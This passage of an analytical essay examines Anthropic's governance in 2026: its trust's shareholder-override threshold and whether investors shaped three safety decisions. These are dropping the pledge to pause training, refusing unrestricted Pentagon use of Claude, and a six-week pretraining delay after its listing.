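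Raising the required majority from 75% to 85% would make the override harder to organise, so the guardians might be able to impose a loss of, say, $300 billion, twice what investors could lose at 75%. Changing the threshold cannot give both the guardians and investors more protection from each other.

Shareholders' power to override the trust matters most in the largest conflicts. A delay that costs $5 billion is unlikely to unite enough shareholders, but a decision to abandon the company's most profitable models might. Anthropic designed the trust mainly for extreme events and didn't expect it to intervene in everyday business, so the override is most likely to be a threat in the situations the trust was meant for.

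The override can have an effect even if nobody uses it. Fried and Reiter expect it to deter Anthropic's trustees from acting as the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did. If a justified intervention would be as expensive as a reckless one, trustees who fear dismissal may avoid both.

Letting shareholders override the guardians may still be worthwhile if investors would otherwise refuse to fund the lab, or if the guardians turn out to be foolish. Organising a shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks, though, while directors can hold back a model the same day. Guardians could therefore probably get three more weeks of tests before anyone stopped them, but they could end a project for good only if the vote to override them failed.

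## Costly safety decisions at Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic had to choose between caution and money three times. On 24 February it dropped a promise to pause training if its safety work fell behind. Two days later it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had delayed its next large training run and would hold back new models. Shareholders didn't vote on any of these decisions, so any influence they had came through the board, their money or private conversations.

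### The promise to pause training

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put those precautions in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". From October 2024, the policy also said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger levels without similar precautions.

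Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the promise to pause. It instead provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports, outside review of those reports, and commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic can still pause, but it no longer has to just because its precautions are late. By the end of May, it had issued three more versions of the policy, according to its own list.

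Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

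Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Kaplan, proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. Both men were founders with large shareholdings. The board included Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Neither the directors' votes nor the trust's advice is public, and no public report describes an outside investor asking for the change.

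Shareholders did stand to gain from the removal of the old promise. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. If there was a 5% chance that the promise would force a pause, and a pause would cut the company's value by a fifth (both figures are invented), then removing the promise was worth 1% of the company to its shareholders, or $3.8 billion.

It is unclear from the timing whether investors influenced the policy change. Anthropic announced the funding round on 12 February, so the new investors had already committed their money when the policy changed and could no longer make their investment conditional on it. But the company would need more money later, and its managers could guess how future investors would view a promise to stop work.

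Competition explains the change at least as well. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone would apply even to a lab with no shareholders, as long as its competitors kept going. OpenAI, which has very different owners, had said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. The Wall Street Journal also attributed Anthropic's change to competition. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this explanation left a lot out but wasn't wrong. He also reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments.

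Competition and shareholders' interests are hard to separate, though, because a pause costs shareholders money when customers leave for a competitor. Ordinary financial investors would probably have made the same change if they had controlled Anthropic. Owners like Jaan Tallinn, who wants training to stop, might have kept the promise.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out these facts, which neither side disputed, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

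Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then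 announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She found no evidence that Anthropic could control or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

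The victory was incomplete because on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). That case concerned a different law, and the judges split two to one. In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which Morse expects the full court to grant (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

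### How much money the refusal put at risk

The Pentagon agreement itself was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of the $19 billion or so a year that Anthropic was then on course to earn.

Hegseth's wider ban put much more revenue at risk. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, many of which also sell to the government. Losing a tenth of that business revenue would have cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion a year, or 15 times the value of the agreement.

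Amazon had more at stake than most shareholders because it also sold cloud services to the Pentagon. Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft had similar conflicts.

### What investors said and did

In early March, Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) and Albergotti's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026) used anonymous sources to describe investors' private contacts with Anthropic and the government. Mathews found four investors who agreed to be named in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (2026).

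| Who | Named? | What they said or reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| J.D. Russell, Alpha Funds | Yes | Respected Anthropic's position, but disliked the public argument and said America's adversaries had fewer constraints |
| Jacques Tohme, Amerocap | Yes | "Did not agree" with Anthropic's position |
| Alberto Emprin, 3LB Seed Capital | Yes | Supported Amodei in an article in Italian |
| Patrick Hable, 3 Comma Capital | Yes | Expected a "net positive" for the company, and thought Amodei was right even if it wasn't |
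| Several investors, in Reuters | No | Supported Anthropic but wanted a solution; some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq, in Reuters | Firms named, sources not | Contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors |
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, in Reuters and Albergotti | Jassy named, sources not | Discussed the dispute with Amodei, and declined to take Anthropic's side when it came up with Hegseth |

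The four named investors split evenly. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors at the time, and none of the four is known to be among the largest.

The anonymous accounts are better evidence of pressure, since Reuters spoke to seven people and they described some of the biggest investors. The accounts are fairly good evidence that investors wanted Anthropic to calm the dispute, but neither report describes an investor telling Amodei to drop either of the two limits. According to Reuters, the talks focused on avoiding a ban that would cover all of the Pentagon's contractors. Investors could try to prevent that by asking Amodei to be more polite or by lobbying the government, and some contacted people they knew in the administration.

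Jassy's comments to Amodei aren't public. His reported silence with Hegseth suggests that Amazon didn't want to risk its relationship with the Pentagon, but it isn't evidence that he asked Anthropic to give in. An industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth on 4 March expressing concern about the designation, though the letter didn't name Anthropic.

Anthropic kept both limits. If investors changed anything, it was probably its tone. Amodei told investors on 3 March that he would keep working towards a solution. Two days later he apologised for the tone of a leaked memo in which he had accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. He might have done both without investors' advice, because he had been exchanging draft contract terms with Michael since December. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very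 close".

### Why Anthropic refused

The simplest explanation for the refusal is that Amodei believed what he said. He had warned about both uses in an essay in January and kept the same position through months of private emails. Government pressure can't explain the refusal, because the government was pressing him to agree.

Anthropic's staff may also have influenced the decision. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei couldn't give in without alienating a core group of employees, and Fortune (2026) made a similar point about losing the trust of top researchers. Anthropic was arranging for employees to sell shares at the time, as OpenAI had been when its board dismissed Sam Altman. If employees had cared mainly about the price of those shares, a compromise should have been less likely to alienate them. This evidence of what employees wanted is indirect, because it comes from investors and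 journalists.

Workers elsewhere also took Anthropic's side. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes a coalition of labour groups that urged Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to refuse the same terms. The request also covered the labs those companies invest in, so the workers were trying to influence Anthropic's shareholders as well as their own employers.

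The refusal brought good publicity, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store the following Monday. Amodei had already refused by then, so the publicity could have been his reason only if he had predicted it. The dispute did not visibly stop the company's growth, partly because Lin had temporarily blocked the wider ban in March. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, nearly as much as it had been on course to earn in a whole year when the dispute began.

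Other owners might well have chosen differently. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none had ever raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the deadline. Fried and Reiter expect this kind of substitution when only one or two labs put their mission first. OpenAI said it had the same red lines as Anthropic, but Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". If Amazon had owned all of Anthropic, it would probably have accepted similar wording to protect its other government business. But a different owner might also have appointed a different chief executive, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ownership from that of Amodei's beliefs.

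### The delay after the listing

Amodei announced the third decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.) The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

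Amodei said the training delay was mainly to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no safety or security incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

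In September, Amodei (2026) had given broader reasons for slowing down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. He also warned that commercial incentives could make the risks worse.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated the effect of the November measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

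The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic continued it as AI took over more of the research. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates cover only the time gained before dangerous systems arrive, not whether six weeks of security work would prevent the theft of a model or how much harm the pause on releases would prevent.

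### Whether shareholders affected the delay

Anthropic's managers had the authority to make these decisions, and the founders' 50.1% of the general vote protected them from angry public shareholders. Nobody has reported whether the managers consulted the board, the trust or any large investor first. Nobody has documented shareholders influencing the November decisions in either direction.

The delay didn't obviously cost shareholders anything at first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. That rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or welcomed Amodei's proposals for laws that would also bind competitors. Other news may have moved the price too. A few hours of trading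 can't show how investors would react to a year-long delay.

The price rise still counts against the argument Rosenbacke and colleagues made in October that the money invested in AI would keep companies from slowing down. Six weeks is a small test of that claim, and Anthropic could afford it. Its contracted bills are $70.7 billion a year, or about $8 billion for six weeks. It had far more than that in cash, and could use much of the computing power for customers or other research in the meantime. The pause on releases could cost more, because it has no fixed end and competitors can keep launching new models.

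Anthropic's need for investors may have affected the timing of the announcement. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently" decided on the delay, but gave no date. Anthropic may have decided before the shares went on sale, in which case people paid $83 without knowing about the delay, or only after it had their money. Buyers had also read a prospectus which, by Mowshowitz's account, said Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, apart from letting in outside evaluators, but a month later the company was slowing down alone.

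The political communication scholar David Karpf had raised a related objection before the listing, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He noted that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay selling shares, and concluded that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. The sale did bring in money that makes a long delay easier to survive, but Anthropic already had enough cash in October to afford a six-week delay without it.

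Amodei's own beliefs are again a likely explanation. He had been calling for a slowdown since September, and in July more than a thousand people at frontier labs had asked for ways to achieve one. Politics probably mattered too, because the essay proposes new laws and presents Anthropic's actions as showing that it believes in them. A chief executive who asks Congress to slow the industry is more convincing if his own company has already slowed down.

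Competition should have discouraged the delay, and Anthropic had cited it in February as a reason not to promise any pause. But a six-week delay is much less risky than an open-ended one. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also backed Amodei's September call, which may have made him less afraid of falling behind competitors. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start training in November, so some of the delay might have happened anyway.

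A board that answered to ordinary investors might have accepted the same six weeks, especially if it expected the share price to rise. It would probably have been more resistant to the pause on releases, because such a pause withholds finished products from paying customers.

### What private conversations hide

The lack of documented pressure over the policy change and the November delay is weak evidence that there was none. Investors usually speak to managers by phone or in meetings, and both sides have reasons to keep those conversations private. During the Pentagon dispute, one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

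The absence of any report that an investor pressed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause is stronger evidence against such pressure if it would have been likely to leak. Someone who initially put the chance of such pressure at 30% should lower that estimate to about 26% if it would become public one time in five, and to about 8% if it would become public four times in five.

Investors' conversations with Anthropic about the Pentagon dispute were probably hard to keep secret. The dispute was already in the news, many investors were involved, and seven people spoke to Reuters within days. A single call about the wording of a safety policy would be much easier to keep secret. Lawsuits can eventually reveal such conversations, as Elon Musk's case did with Microsoft's messages about OpenAI's board, but that took more than two years. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon made Amodei's emails with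 Michael public because the government had to justify its actions, but nobody has had to produce Amodei's messages to Jassy.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to record who made an important decision, and who challenged it, before acting on it. If those records included calls from shareholders, an outside supervisor could check for pressure that the public never hears about. The records would still miss cases where nobody needed to call because managers already knew what investors wanted.
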